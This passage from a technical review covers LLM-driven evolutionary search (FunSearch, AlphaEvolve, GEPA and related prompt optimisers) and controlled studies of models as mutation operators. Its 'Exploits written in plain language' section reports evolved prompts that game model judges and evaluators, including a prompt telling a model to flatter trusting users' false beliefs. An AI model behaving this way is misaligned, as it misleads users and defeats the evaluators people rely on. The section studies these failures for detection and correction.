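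Within a group, FunSearch is more likely to choose shorter programs as parents. The evaluation function measures only the size of a cap set, so this preference for brevity is a second criterion, built into FunSearch rather than set by the mathematician who writes the evaluation function.

In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 strings, compared with a previous best of 496. Only 4 of 140 runs found it. In three to seven dimensions, FunSearch matched the best known sizes. The size of the largest cap set in n dimensions grows roughly like Cⁿ, and FunSearch raised the lower bound on C from 2.2180 to 2.2202. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe this as the largest improvement in 20 years, though it remains far from the upper bound of 2.756. The set of 512 alone gives a lower bound of only 512^(1/8), or about 2.18. The better bound came from a search for admissible sets, which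 are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones.

The researchers contributed to that bound during the search. They read the program behind one 12-digit recipe and noticed that it treated the digits in four groups of three, and that rotating the digits within a group left the recipe unchanged. They then restricted the search to symmetric recipes. In this much smaller space, FunSearch found longer recipes, which gave the new bound.

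The symmetry is also a clear example of a search favouring some candidates over others with the same score. The score counts only members, so all full-size recipes tie. According to the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, fewer than 1% of the full-size 12-digit recipes are symmetric. Three of five runs found a full-size recipe, and all three recipes were symmetric. If those runs had drawn full-size recipes at random, the chance of this would have been less than one in a million. Romera-Paredes and colleagues point out that symmetric recipes take less code to specify and that models trained on human code tend to write code with similar traits. The preference for short parents probably also contributed, but the runs don't show how much each cause mattered. The bias was useful because it gave the researchers a pattern they could understand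 and exploit.

FunSearch also evolved rules for online bin packing, where a program must assign each item to a bin as it arrives, using as few bins as possible. Two common rules are first fit, which uses the first bin with room, and best fit, which uses the fullest bin with room. FunSearch started from best fit and evolved the function that ranks the bins. The table gives the percentage of bins used beyond a theoretical minimum. OR1 and OR4 are standard benchmarks, with more items in OR4, and the Weibull data resemble many real scheduling problems.

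| Rule | OR1 | OR4 | Weibull, 5,000 items | Weibull, 100,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | 6.42% | 5.23% | 4.23% | 4.00% |
| Best fit | 5.81% | 4.94% | 3.98% | 3.79% |
| FunSearch | 5.30% | 2.47% | 0.68% | 0.03% |

Several of the evolved rules choose the tightest bin only if the item almost fills it. Otherwise they usually pick a bin with more room, which avoids leaving gaps too small for any later item. People can read and check these rules before using them.

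The supplement also compares the language model with random mutation in the same evolutionary loop. Romera-Paredes and colleagues designed mutations that insert, delete or change operations, and tuned them so that they could produce some of FunSearch's best programs. On a problem whose complete set has 3,003 members, two of five runs with Codey found the whole set, which took about two million programs. The random runs stalled at least 240 members short, even after more than 50 million programs. The researchers kept finding operations that their random operator lacked, so it may have been unable to produce some good programs however long it ran. It still did better than they expected, which they credit to the skeleton and the rest of the evolutionary loop. Removing the skeleton or the evolution also particularly hurt the runs with the language model.

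### How AlphaEvolve works

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, in May 2025. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, compare the two systems as follows.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that evolves | One Python function of up to 10–20 lines | A whole file of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Samples from the model | Millions | Thousands |
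| Choice of model | Small models, with no benefit from larger ones | Better results from the strongest models |
| Evaluation | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, in parallel, on specialised chips |
| Prompt | Earlier solutions | Earlier solutions, background and feedback |
| Objective | One score | One or more scores |

The user places special comments around the only blocks of code that AlphaEvolve can change. The code inside the blocks is the seed program, which can be as crude as a one-line function that returns a constant. The code outside them is the skeleton. The user also writes an evaluation function that runs each candidate and returns its scores. In the example that Novikov and colleagues print, this function is outside the marked blocks, so AlphaEvolve cannot edit it, although a candidate can still exploit a weakness in it.

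Each AlphaEvolve prompt contains a parent program, other programs from the archive, their scores and instructions for proposing a change. The user can add equations, code or whole research papers, and can supply alternative wordings that the software samples at random. The user can also let the language model suggest instructions and context, which AlphaEvolve evolves in a separate archive.

The model usually returns a diff that lists passages to find in the current program and their replacements. For very short programs, the user can request a complete rewrite instead. In the printed example, the program trains an image classifier. The model's diff expands three blocks of layers to six and changes the optimiser, and the accompanying explanation is that the network has too little capacity. The published version used two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced many quick proposals, and the more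 capable Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributed better ones.

AlphaEvolve first runs each new program on a small test. The user can then add harder tests in stages, each open only to programs that did well on the earlier ones. This saves computation, since a full evaluation can take around 100 hours of it, though AlphaEvolve can spread the work over many machines. In practice, the stages are part of the fitness function, because a program that does poorly on easy cases never reaches the hard ones, even if it would have scored best on them.

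Some qualities are difficult to score with code, and Novikov and colleagues give simplicity as an example. A user can have a language model grade programs on such a quality, and AlphaEvolve will add the grade to the other scores or discard programs that fail. The user still chooses simplicity as a criterion, but the model's training helps determine which programs it grades as simple. Novikov and colleagues did not test the effect of this grading in their ablations.

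The scored program then goes into the archive, which supplies examples for later prompts. Novikov and colleagues found that adding more scores often improved results on the target score. They suggest this may be because programs that excel in different ways have different structures, so the model sees more varied examples. A designer can therefore add a score solely to make the search more diverse.

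### Results and ablations

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrix multiplication. The standard method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices uses 64 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice handles 4 × 4 matrices with 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that uses 48 for matrices of complex numbers. Other methods with fewer than 49 existed, but they either worked only in special number systems or could not be applied repeatedly to larger matrices, where the savings are greater. AlphaEvolve improved on the best known count for 14 of the matrix sizes that Novikov and colleagues tested.

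The program AlphaEvolve evolved for this task searches for a multiplication method by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts numbers to reduce an error measure called a loss. Over 15 mutations, AlphaEvolve rewrote much of the program, including the loss. For instance, it added random noise and a penalty for numbers that were not close to whole or half numbers. The score used to select programs stayed the same and recorded the fewest multiplications a program achieved and how often it achieved them from different random starts. AlphaEvolve can therefore rewrite the loss that a program minimizes as it runs, but not the score that determines whether the search keeps that program.

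The researchers steered this search through both the evaluator and the prompt. The evaluator rounded every number to the nearest whole or half number, so that a method had to be exactly right. The prompt asked the model in plain English for solutions close to such numbers, but this was advice rather than a rule.

Novikov and colleagues also tested the system on this task with parts removed or restricted. In separate tests, they replaced the mixture of models with a single small one, left out the background text, turned off the evolved prompts, and allowed only the loss function to change. They also tested a version without evolution, in which the model received the same initial program every time. All of these versions did worse than the full system. So did the versions without background text and without evolution when the researchers tested them on the kissing number problem, which asks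 how many equal spheres can touch a central one. This evidence is fairly thin because it covers only two mathematical tasks, with three runs per target. Controlled experiments by other researchers have since tested more thoroughly whether the evolutionary part matters.

FunSearch did worse without its skeleton, whereas AlphaEvolve did worse when the researchers limited it to one function. The tasks and models differed, so this comparison is only suggestive. If it reflects a general pattern, designers who use stronger models will have a reason to keep less of the program fixed, and more of the result will then depend on the variation operator.

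Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of them and beat it in about 20%. Many of the improvements were small. In 11 dimensions, it arranged 593 spheres around a central one, one more than the previous record. In a circle-packing problem, it raised the best known sum of radii from 2.6340 to 2.6358. Mathematicians suggested most of the problems in which AlphaEvolve made a discovery and advised on how to turn them into scores.

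### Inside Google

Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own computing systems. The figures for these uses are the company's own measurements.

The simplest example is a rule that helps assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres. If a machine runs out of memory, its free processors are wasted. The evolved rule gives each machine a score of −(c + m + m/c + c/m), where c is the share of the machine's free processing power that the job would use and m is the share of its free memory. Higher scores are better. A machine scores −3 if the job would use half of each resource. If the machine had five times as much free memory, the job would use only a tenth of it, and the score would drop to −5.8. The rule thus favours machines on which the job would use similar shares of both resources. It also favours machines with plenty of room, since a machine scores −2.2 if the job would use a tenth of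 each.

AlphaEvolve evolved a formula for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centers, starting from the one already in use. A simulator that replayed past workloads scored each candidate, and Google tested the resulting formula on newer data before deploying it. According to Novikov and colleagues, the formula recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. The scheduler considers only machines that can run the job, so a bad formula could waste capacity but could not assign a job to an unsuitable machine. Novikov and colleagues preferred AlphaEvolve to deep reinforcement learning partly because engineers can read and debug the formula.

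The other uses were also checked by more than the score. AlphaEvolve made an operation used to train Gemini 23% faster on average, which cut total training time by 1%. Half of the input sizes were used during evolution, and the other half were used to test the result. AlphaEvolve also removed some unnecessary bits from a chip circuit, and engineers confirmed that the circuit still worked, although a tool used later in the design process independently found the same saving. Novikov and colleagues report that the work on the training operation took days instead of several months. Google DeepMind's announcement from the same week, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the comparison as days instead of weeks, so the comparison with human effort is only approximate.

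### Sixty-seven mathematical problems

In late 2025, Georgiev and colleagues reported a much larger set of mathematical experiments, in which they tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and included the failures. It rediscovered the best known result in most cases, improved on it in several and fell short in others. Setting up a problem usually took at most a few hours. They accept that experts using traditional methods could probably have matched some of the improvements, but they argue that AlphaEvolve makes it practical to work on many problems at once.

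When AlphaEvolve is used in search mode, each program receives the best construction found so far and has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve it. The final result may come from a chain of programs in which early ones make large changes and later ones make fine adjustments. Such a chain is hard to interpret, but a mathematician can still study the construction it produces.

In generalizer mode, a program has to solve the problem for any size, and the evaluator averages its performance over many sizes. Georgiev and colleagues used this mode to search for small finite-field Kakeya sets. These are sets of points that contain a line in every direction, where the coordinates are remainders modulo a prime p. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction of size p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5, it uses 53 of the 125 points.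 The improvement is slight, because the previous best bound had the same first two terms and an unspecified error proportional to p.

The evaluator could test only finitely many primes, so a high score did not prove that the construction always works. Deep Think, a reasoning system from Google DeepMind, derived a general proof, and DeepMind's AlphaProof turned it into a form that a computer can check. The proofs in four and five dimensions were too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked them by hand. When a claim covers infinitely many cases, the score can identify a promising candidate, but a person or another system has to confirm that it works in every case.

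An experiment on Nikodym sets shows how much the prompt can affect the result. A set of points in a plane is a Nikodym set if every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is again to make the set small. For a plane with q² points, where q is a perfect square, mathematicians already knew how to leave out roughly q^(3/2) points. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve left out only on the order of q·log q. For q = 101², ignoring constant factors, that is about 94,000 points instead of about a million. When the prompt stated that the smaller set size was possible, AlphaEvolve immediately found constructions that left out a fixed fraction of q^(3/2) points, and eventually matched the known result.

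The evaluator was presumably the same in both runs, and the hint stated only how good an answer could be, not how to build the set. The hint still moved the proposals to a different family of constructions, so a designer can influence the search considerably by telling the model what to expect. However, someone working on an open problem doesn't know the right target.

Georgiev and colleagues also compared two language models on a simpler problem. One model cost about 15 times as much as the other for input and 30 times as much for output. The cheaper model needed about twice as many calls but was still far less expensive overall, and it could beat the published bound for a few dollars. But on Nikodym sets, it never reached the most elaborate constructions. They also found that runs with only strong models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used a weaker one, possibly because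 the weaker model suggested different approaches. This fits the findings on mutation bias in bacteria.

The design of the score also mattered. In a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, Georgiev and colleagues had more success with a score based on the distances between cylinders than with a count of touching cylinders, because the distances gave credit for near misses. AlphaEvolve's solutions sometimes generalised better when it was shown less data, such as only its best solutions for small cases. The user still chooses the score and the data, which takes some skill, and subject experts always got much better results from AlphaEvolve than other users did.

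Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding combinations of standard ideas that nobody had had time to try, but is probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights. AlphaEvolve dates from 2025, and AI has since advanced. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) lists later results from OpenAI's models, including solutions to many of the open problems posed by Paul Erdős and ten results on longstanding problems from its Astra model. A stronger model in the loop might go beyond the limits that Georgiev and colleagues found, though their results can't show how far.

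### From research system to product

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (May 2026) describes a much wider range of uses. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve improved a model that corrects DNA sequencing errors, reducing errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. It raised the share of electricity grid problems for which another model found a workable solution from 14% to over 88%. It also suggested quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier ones and cut by 20% the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage. FM Logistic, a commercial customer, reportedly improved its routes by 10.4%.

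These claims come from Google and its customers, and the account is a selection of successes. It gives no failure rate and few details about how each comparison was made, so the figures are better evidence of where people use AlphaEvolve than of how well it usually works. A cap set of 512 strings is correct whatever produced it, but many of these examples, such as a routing program or a DNA model, have to perform well on future data that wasn't in the evaluator.

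AlphaEvolve became generally available to Google Cloud customers on 9 July 2026, after a private preview that began in December 2025. According to *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* (Beyer, 2026), a customer provides a baseline algorithm and goals and receives improved code that people can read, so customers still set the criterion for improvement. But the researchers who published the early results had expert help in writing their prompts and evaluators, and many customers will have to learn to write their own.

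## Published systems that evolve prompts

Much of the skill in using AlphaEvolve is in wording its prompts, and AlphaEvolve can evolve some of that wording itself. Other systems evolve prompts as their main product. In those systems, each candidate is a set of instructions, such as "Solve the problem step by step and give the answer as a number", that a language model receives along with a question.

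Prompts suit evolutionary search. They are text, so a program can store, copy and edit them. The program can score a prompt by giving it to a model with a set of questions whose answers are known and counting how many the model gets right. A language model can rewrite a prompt into a different one that still makes sense, which random word changes would rarely do. The search doesn't change the weights of the model that answers the questions, so it works even on commercial models that users can't retrain.

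### Evolutionary algorithms carried out in words

*EvoPrompt* (2023) uses a language model to carry out the steps of two standard evolutionary algorithms. In the genetic algorithm, the model combines two parent prompts and then alters the result. The other algorithm, differential evolution, was designed for lists of numbers. It subtracts one candidate from another and adds a multiple of the difference to a third. Prompts can't be subtracted, so the model finds the phrases in which two prompts differ, changes them and works them into another prompt. On 31 datasets, the evolved prompts did better than hand-written instructions and prompts from earlier automatic methods.

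In EvoPrompt, a person writes the mutation instructions, which stay fixed. *Promptbreeder* (2023) evolves these instructions too. Each candidate contains a task prompt, which the model follows to answer questions, and a mutation prompt, which it follows to rewrite the task prompt.

In one generation, Promptbreeder picks two candidates at random and compares their scores on a sample of questions. Suppose the winner's task prompt is "Solve the problem step by step" and its mutation prompt is "Rewrite this instruction for someone who makes careless mistakes". The model applies the mutation prompt to the task prompt and might produce "Solve the problem step by step, then check each sum". The new candidate replaces the loser. Sometimes the model also rewrites the mutation prompt, and the new candidate inherits the rewritten version, which changes how its own task prompt will be mutated. A mutation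 prompt has no score of its own and spreads only if the task prompts it produces do well.

In 2023, Promptbreeder outperformed well-known hand-written prompts on arithmetic benchmarks, though models have improved so much since then that the result is mostly of historical interest. *Promptbreeder* notes that the system creates new ways to generate mutants but not to evaluate them. The designer therefore gives up some control over how candidates vary but still decides how they are evaluated.

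### How GEPA uses written feedback

*GEPA* (Genetic-Pareto; Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) evolves the prompts of systems that can contain several model calls, such as one that writes search queries and another that answers the question. It uses records of the system's runs because a score contains very little information about why a prompt failed. If a system needs four documents to answer a question and finds only three, its answer may simply count as wrong, although the record of the run shows which document is missing.

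In each round, GEPA runs a parent on three training questions and records the model's inputs, reasoning and outputs. The evaluator returns a score and, where possible, a written comment, such as a compiler error or a list of missing documents. A language model then receives one of the parent's prompts with these records and comments, identifies what went wrong, and writes a new prompt. GEPA runs the new version on the same three questions and discards it unless the score improves. It scores the remaining versions on a larger validation set, often of 300 questions, and adds them to the archive.

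Three questions are too few to show reliably whether a new version is better than its parent. If each has an independent 50% chance of answering any question correctly, the new version will still beat its parent about a third of the time. Most of the selection therefore has to happen on the validation set.

GEPA does this partly through its choice of parents. It finds the candidates that score best on at least one validation question, then picks among them with probability proportional to the number of questions on which each is best. In the example below, three candidates are each scored from 0 to 1 on four questions.

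| Candidate | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Average | Chance of being the parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.700 | 75% |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.450 | 25% |
| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.725 | 0% |

A is best on three questions and B on one, so A is three times as likely to be chosen as the parent. C has the highest average but isn't best on any question, so it can't be chosen. B does badly overall, but its prompt presumably contains something useful for question 4 that the others lack. If two candidates tie for the top score on a question, both count as best on it, but GEPA first removes any candidate if another scores at least as well on every question and better on at least one.

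When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average, which here would be C. It applies the designer's criterion to pick this final prompt, but uses a different rule to choose parents during the search. In Agrawal and colleagues' tests on four tasks, choosing parents by that rule raised the average score by 12.4 points over the starting prompts, compared with 6.1 points when the search always built on the candidate with the highest average.

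Written feedback also lets the designer influence variation without changing the score. In one experiment, a model wrote code for a specialised AMD chip, and the score measured how fully the code used the chip's vector unit. The model averaged 4.25% by itself and 16.33% when it could look things up in technical manuals. It reached 30.52% with GEPA, whose feedback included manual sections chosen to match each error message.

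### Comparison with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to improve a model from scores. Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which a model makes several attempts at each question and training adjusts its weights to make the better attempts more likely. GRPO used 24,000 scored attempts, or rollouts, per task. The table gives test scores, in per cent, for Qwen3 8B, a small open model.

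| Benchmark | Before | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (answering without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
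| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA won on five of the six benchmarks. It used most of its rollouts to score candidates and needed only 79 to 737 training rollouts to find its best prompts.

However, GEPA received more information than GRPO. On HotpotQA and HoVer, GEPA's feedback listed the documents that the system had failed to find, while GRPO received only a score, so part of GEPA's lead may come from the feedback rather than from evolution. GRPO also improved HotpotQA results surprisingly little and made IFBench results slightly worse, so a better-tuned run might have narrowed the gap. But Agrawal and colleagues tried several settings by hand, and a heavier form of GRPO training left a similar gap on a version of HoVer.

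Later work suggests that the advantage depends on the task. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, cites a study by Chang and Chen in which a simpler prompt search was competitive and GRPO did better on some tasks. *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) compares random search informed by errors, a genetic algorithm and a search guided by AI agents on three benchmarks, and none was best on all three.

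*LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark of everyday interactions between people and robots, offers some evidence on when prompts are enough. GEPA helped a model that often wrote replies without using the tool that says them aloud, a mistake that an instruction can correct. It did not help a model that already used its tools. Training the first model's weights still added 13.3 points over the best prompt, though the training data came partly from the benchmark's own simulator.

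Changing the prompt cannot fix every failure, so *FAPO* (2026) first searches for better prompts and, if that is not enough, changes the system around them. On HoVer, it extended the document search from three steps to four or five. It usually outperformed GEPA, except on AIME, where its own gains were within the noise.

*P^2O* (2026) combines GEPA with reinforcement learning, using evolved prompts to draw out behaviour that training then builds into the weights. A stronger model wrote prompts that averaged 24.4% on hard questions, against 16.2% for the alternative set, but they did not produce the better model after training. The score used to select prompts was therefore a poor predictor of their usefulness for training.

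### Prompts that memorise their training questions

Evolved prompts tend to get longer. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), one model reviews another model's work. GEPA expanded the reviewer's instructions from 358 to 1,599 tokens, adding checklists of errors and notes on unusual cases. Accuracy on the two reported measures rose by 1.5 and 2.8 points.

GEPA's instructions probably contribute to this growth. They tell the model to collect "niche and domain specific factual information" from the examples, because the information may not be available later. One evolved prompt for HotpotQA contains general advice on writing search queries, but also a suggestion to search for the population of the Madeira archipelago in 2011, which looks like a leftover from a training question. The instruction is a hand-written mutation bias towards prompts that keep specific details.

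Such a bias can do harm when the tasks change. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) used GEPA to improve an agent that solves difficult tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103, mostly lessons about individual tasks, and the success rate rose from 62.5% to 70.8%. When they added new tasks, the success rate on the whole set was 54.5% for the agent with the evolved prompt and 56.8% for the original agent. A second round of evolution on all the tasks produced a 195-line prompt and a success rate of 72.7%.

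The drop below the original agent is weak evidence of overfitting. The percentages fit a test of 22 tasks, each run twice, in which case 54.5% and 56.8% differ by one run in 44. The lost advantage and the task-by-task notes in the prompt are better evidence. Wang and colleagues work for the company that makes the winning method, which rejects any change that breaks a task the agent could already do.

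*MAGE* (2026) reports a much larger failure on mathematical questions. Prompts that GEPA evolved on 30 training questions scored 34.0% on 50 test questions, compared with 62.4% for the original prompt. These are averages over five runs, and the gap is far larger than the variation between runs. A standard hand-written prompt scored 70.0% without any search. *MAGE* also proposes a rival method, and 30 questions is a small training set, but the result shows that a search can keep the best-scoring prompts and still produce prompts that perform much worse than the original.

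An evolved prompt may also suit one model but not another. Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts evolved with Qwen3 8B raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 points for those evolved with GPT-4.1 Mini. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) found less transfer. Its evolved prompts worked best on DeepSeek-V3.2, the model used in the search, but hand-written prompts did better on Claude Sonnet 4.6. A company that changes models may therefore have to repeat the search.

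Evolution can also find patterns that the designer meant to hide. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), agents had to act without seeing a label that marked some cases as unsafe, and GEPA's feedback omitted the label too. The evolved prompts still included instructions to use visible cues that predicted it. Researchers who hide information to study how agents behave without it need to know when this happens, and in this case they could find out by reading the prompts.

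### Exploits written in plain language

A prompt that exploits the evaluator also has to contain the words that make the exploit work. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) gives examples from several months of automatic prompt improvement on contract review and code assessment. Like Sander's circle-packing script, the system keeps one current version and replaces it when a change scores well.

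In one case, a model judge checked whether an agent's explanations agreed with those of human reviewers. The judge favoured explanations that used certain terms, so the search added an instruction to open every explanation with standard text full of them. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding defects.

An error in the reference answers caused a worse problem. A contract that lacked required tax clauses was labeled "compliant", so the agent lost marks for correctly pointing out the omission. As a result, the search deleted the tax rules from the prompt.

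Another search was supposed to improve the prompt of a model that rated code from 1 to 5. It replaced the whole list of criteria with a placeholder, and the model's replies no longer contained ratings. The evaluation software recorded each missing rating as a 3. Human ratings were closer to 3 than the model's original 4s and 5s had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the search selected the prompt with the placeholder. A person discovered the problem during an audit.

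These are one engineer's reports of single runs, so they can't show how common such failures are. *PrefPO* (2026) tried to measure this and found that TextGrad, another method that rewrites prompts from written feedback, produced prompts that gamed the evaluation criteria 86% of the time, compared with 37% for the paper's own method. Only a model judged what counted as gaming, so both figures depend on how good its judgments are.

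In all three of Wahi's cases, anyone reading the prompt could have seen that something was wrong. Biddulph and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, tested whether this holds more generally by running GEPA with three deliberately exploitable scores. The first rewarded the model for following hints towards wrong answers in multiple-choice questions. For the second, the model built chains of words and criticised its own work, and a model judge marked it down for any flaw it admitted. The third rewarded the model for agreeing with the false beliefs of users who tended to trust it, but not with those of sceptical users.

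In the third test, one evolved prompt set out the whole strategy, instructing the model to check the user's history, debunk the suspicions of people who consult professionals, and tell people who act on "blind trust" that their suspicions are true. Across the three tests, prompts that caused frequent reward hacking described the hacking in a large majority of cases. Models trained by reinforcement learning to hack at similar rates mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning. The comparison favours prompts because the researchers chose tasks on which a model can hack without reasoning about it in writing.

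A language model then deleted the descriptions of hacking from the prompts. In general, hacking decreased, the useful instructions remained, and performance on the real task improved. This gives designers unusual control, because a winning prompt is much easier to edit after the search than a trained model's weights.

On two of the three tasks, no prompt scored as high as reinforcement learning, so some of what training taught the models may be hard to put into words. If a model already exploits the score without being told to, adding an instruction to do so does not raise the score, and the prompt may not reveal the exploit. In a few cases, text left in the edited prompts still caused some hacking, although it did not describe hacking.

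Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score so that GEPA searched for prompts that made GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics while still stating the task correctly. The winning prompt added a few facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to the usual instructions. Most people would find these facts odd but harmless, yet accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. The model ended most answers by copying the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of filling in its result.

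Designers therefore have to test evolved prompts on new questions as well as read them. In Wahi's largest set of cases, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used in the search and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. The second gain is encouraging, although it amounts to only two cases. Wahi also points out that new questions can show that a prompt has memorised its training cases, but if the same biased judge marks the answers, a prompt that exploits the judge's bias will do well on the new questions too.

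## Controlled experiments on the model as mutation operator

When a search succeeds, it is hard to tell what the language model contributed as a mutation operator, because the selection rule, the starting program and the evaluator also affect the result. Several recent studies separate these influences by turning off selection, choosing parents without regard to their scores, or recording every edit in a run.

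### Mutation without selection

Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, asked a language model to mutate a program, then to mutate the result, and so on for 300 steps. They accepted every valid program, good or bad. Without selection, only the transmission term of the Price equation remains, so any trend in such a chain comes from the operator.

The programs control an agent on a grid. A very short one might tell the agent to turn left if there is a wall ahead and otherwise move forward. Gurkan and colleagues counted the different programs and structures that each chain visited. A program's structure is its arrangement of conditions, loops and sequences, regardless of which sensor test, logical operator, direction or action fills each slot. Changing "turn left" to "turn right" therefore produces a new program with the same structure. Even the structure of this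 short example allows 192 programs, because the language has four sensor tests, three directions and four actions, and the example has two slots for actions.

For comparison, a classical mutation operator visited about 270 programs and 143 structures over 300 steps. This operator replaces a random branch of the program with a randomly generated one.

The main experiment ran 150 chains with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, one for each combination of 50 instruction wordings and three starting programs. In 87% of the chains, the model visited fewer than 20 different structures, and the median was about 10. In 71%, it visited fewer than 100 different programs. Most chains produced the bulk of their new programs in the first 50 to 100 steps and then repeated short cycles. In one chain, the same two programs alternated for most of the 300 steps.

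The wording made a large difference. Gurkan and colleagues ran four of the instructions 30 times each, with these average results:

| Instruction | Programs visited | Structures visited |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications." | 269 | 140 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications." | 52 | 6 |
| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured." | 44 | 16 |
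| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." | 52 | 1.7 |

With the first instruction, the model explored about as widely as the random operator. The other three all ask for small changes, so the model may have explored less because it followed them. This can explain at most part of the result. Of the 50 instructions, 19 ask for changes that are small, slight, minor, subtle or incremental. Even if all 57 chains with those instructions stayed below 20 structures, at least 73 of the other 93 chains did too. Small changes don't explain the loops either, since a long series of small random changes would keep reaching new programs.

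Gurkan and colleagues also tried four instructions on seven models, counting versions with and without reasoning (working through a problem before answering) separately. Claude Sonnet 4 visited as few as six programs, all with the same structure. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning visited up to 225 structures, far more than the random operator. Reasoning increased variety in both models that they tested with and without it. However, they ran only one chain for each combination of model and instruction. Some models also needed many retries to write a valid program, which may itself have added variety.

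These experiments cover one tiny programming language, and a model may produce more varied programs in Python, which is far more common in its training data. They also measure structure rather than behaviour, so agents in a chain may share a structure and still act quite differently. The prompt contains no goal or score, so the experiments measure the model's mutation bias when nothing in the prompt favours one change over another. A real search adds scores, other programs and selection, any of which might break a loop, but Gurkan and colleagues leave open how well they do so.

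The method is useful to designers even if the averages don't carry over to other languages. A chain without selection needs no evaluator, so it is an easy way to sample a model's tendencies. Gurkan and colleagues recommend running such chains before a search to find an instruction that keeps the model exploring. They found that instructions with similar meanings could produce very different chains, so reading an instruction is a poor way to predict its effect.

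### Steering the operator

*ELMER* trains a model to change a program by a requested amount. The programs are trading strategies, and the amount of change is the share of hours in which the parent's and child's trading signals differ when both run on the same historical prices. An edit that rewrites half the program without changing any signal counts as no change.

To make training examples, the researchers changed good strategies with a classical, hand-written mutation operator and kept the changes that made them worse. They then reversed these changes, so that each example showed a worse strategy turning into a better one. They labelled each example low, medium or high by how much the behaviour changed, and used the examples to train Qwen3 8B, a small open model. In a second stage, they compared two children of the same parent and trained the model to prefer the one whose change was closer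 to the requested size.

After both training stages, the rank correlation between the requested and actual amount of change was 0.824, where 1 would be a perfect match in order, compared with 0.310 after the first stage alone. A version given the labels in its prompt but not trained on the measured changes reached only 0.018. At the low setting, 86% of the fully trained model's edits changed a numerical parameter. At the high setting, fewer than 1% did, and the model mostly replaced market indicators, swapped comparisons or restructured the strategy.

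With this extra control, the fully trained model improved faster on the validation data than the version with one stage of training, but it did not clearly produce better strategies. On later market data, its strategies had an average Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of 0.448, compared with 0.481 for the other version. The experiment also controls the size of each change but not the variety across a series of changes. A model could make a large change and then reverse it, and *ELMER* reports no chains of changes made without selection, which would show whether this happens.

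The labels in the prompt had almost no effect in these tests, but a single phrase completely changed how Gurkan and colleagues' operator behaved. Although the models and tasks differ, the results together suggest that wording can strongly affect an operator without producing the effect the words describe.

Designers can also work around a model's habits by giving it fewer decisions. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this in a search for neural network designs. An ordinary algorithm chooses the type of edit, such as swapping or inserting a component, and often also where to make it or which component to use. Qwen3 8B fills in the remaining details so that the network works. Some prompts ask the model to rely on its knowledge, some ask it to go against that knowledge, and some leave it very little to decide.

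The experiments started from a small image classifier with 24.2% accuracy. Each test generated 100 new designs and trained each one only briefly.

| How the search chose its edits | Accuracy of the best design |
|---|---|
| The model rewrote the code freely | 28.6% |
| The model chose among structured edits | 33.4% |
| Randomly chosen ideas from research papers | 35.0% |
| The algorithm chose the direction, with prompts that relied on or opposed the model's knowledge | 34.0% |
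| The same, plus prompts that left the model little to decide | 36.2% |

Replacing free-form code with structured edits produced the largest gain in the table and also made it harder to produce a broken network. Taking further decisions away from the model added 2.7 points. Two more changes, repeating the kinds of edit that had worked and keeping statistics on which ones succeeded, raised accuracy to 40.8%. A different way of keeping those statistics gave only 33.2%, so accuracy depended heavily on how they were kept. Yoshimura and colleagues do not report run-to-run variation for these tests, which makes the smaller differences hard to interpret.

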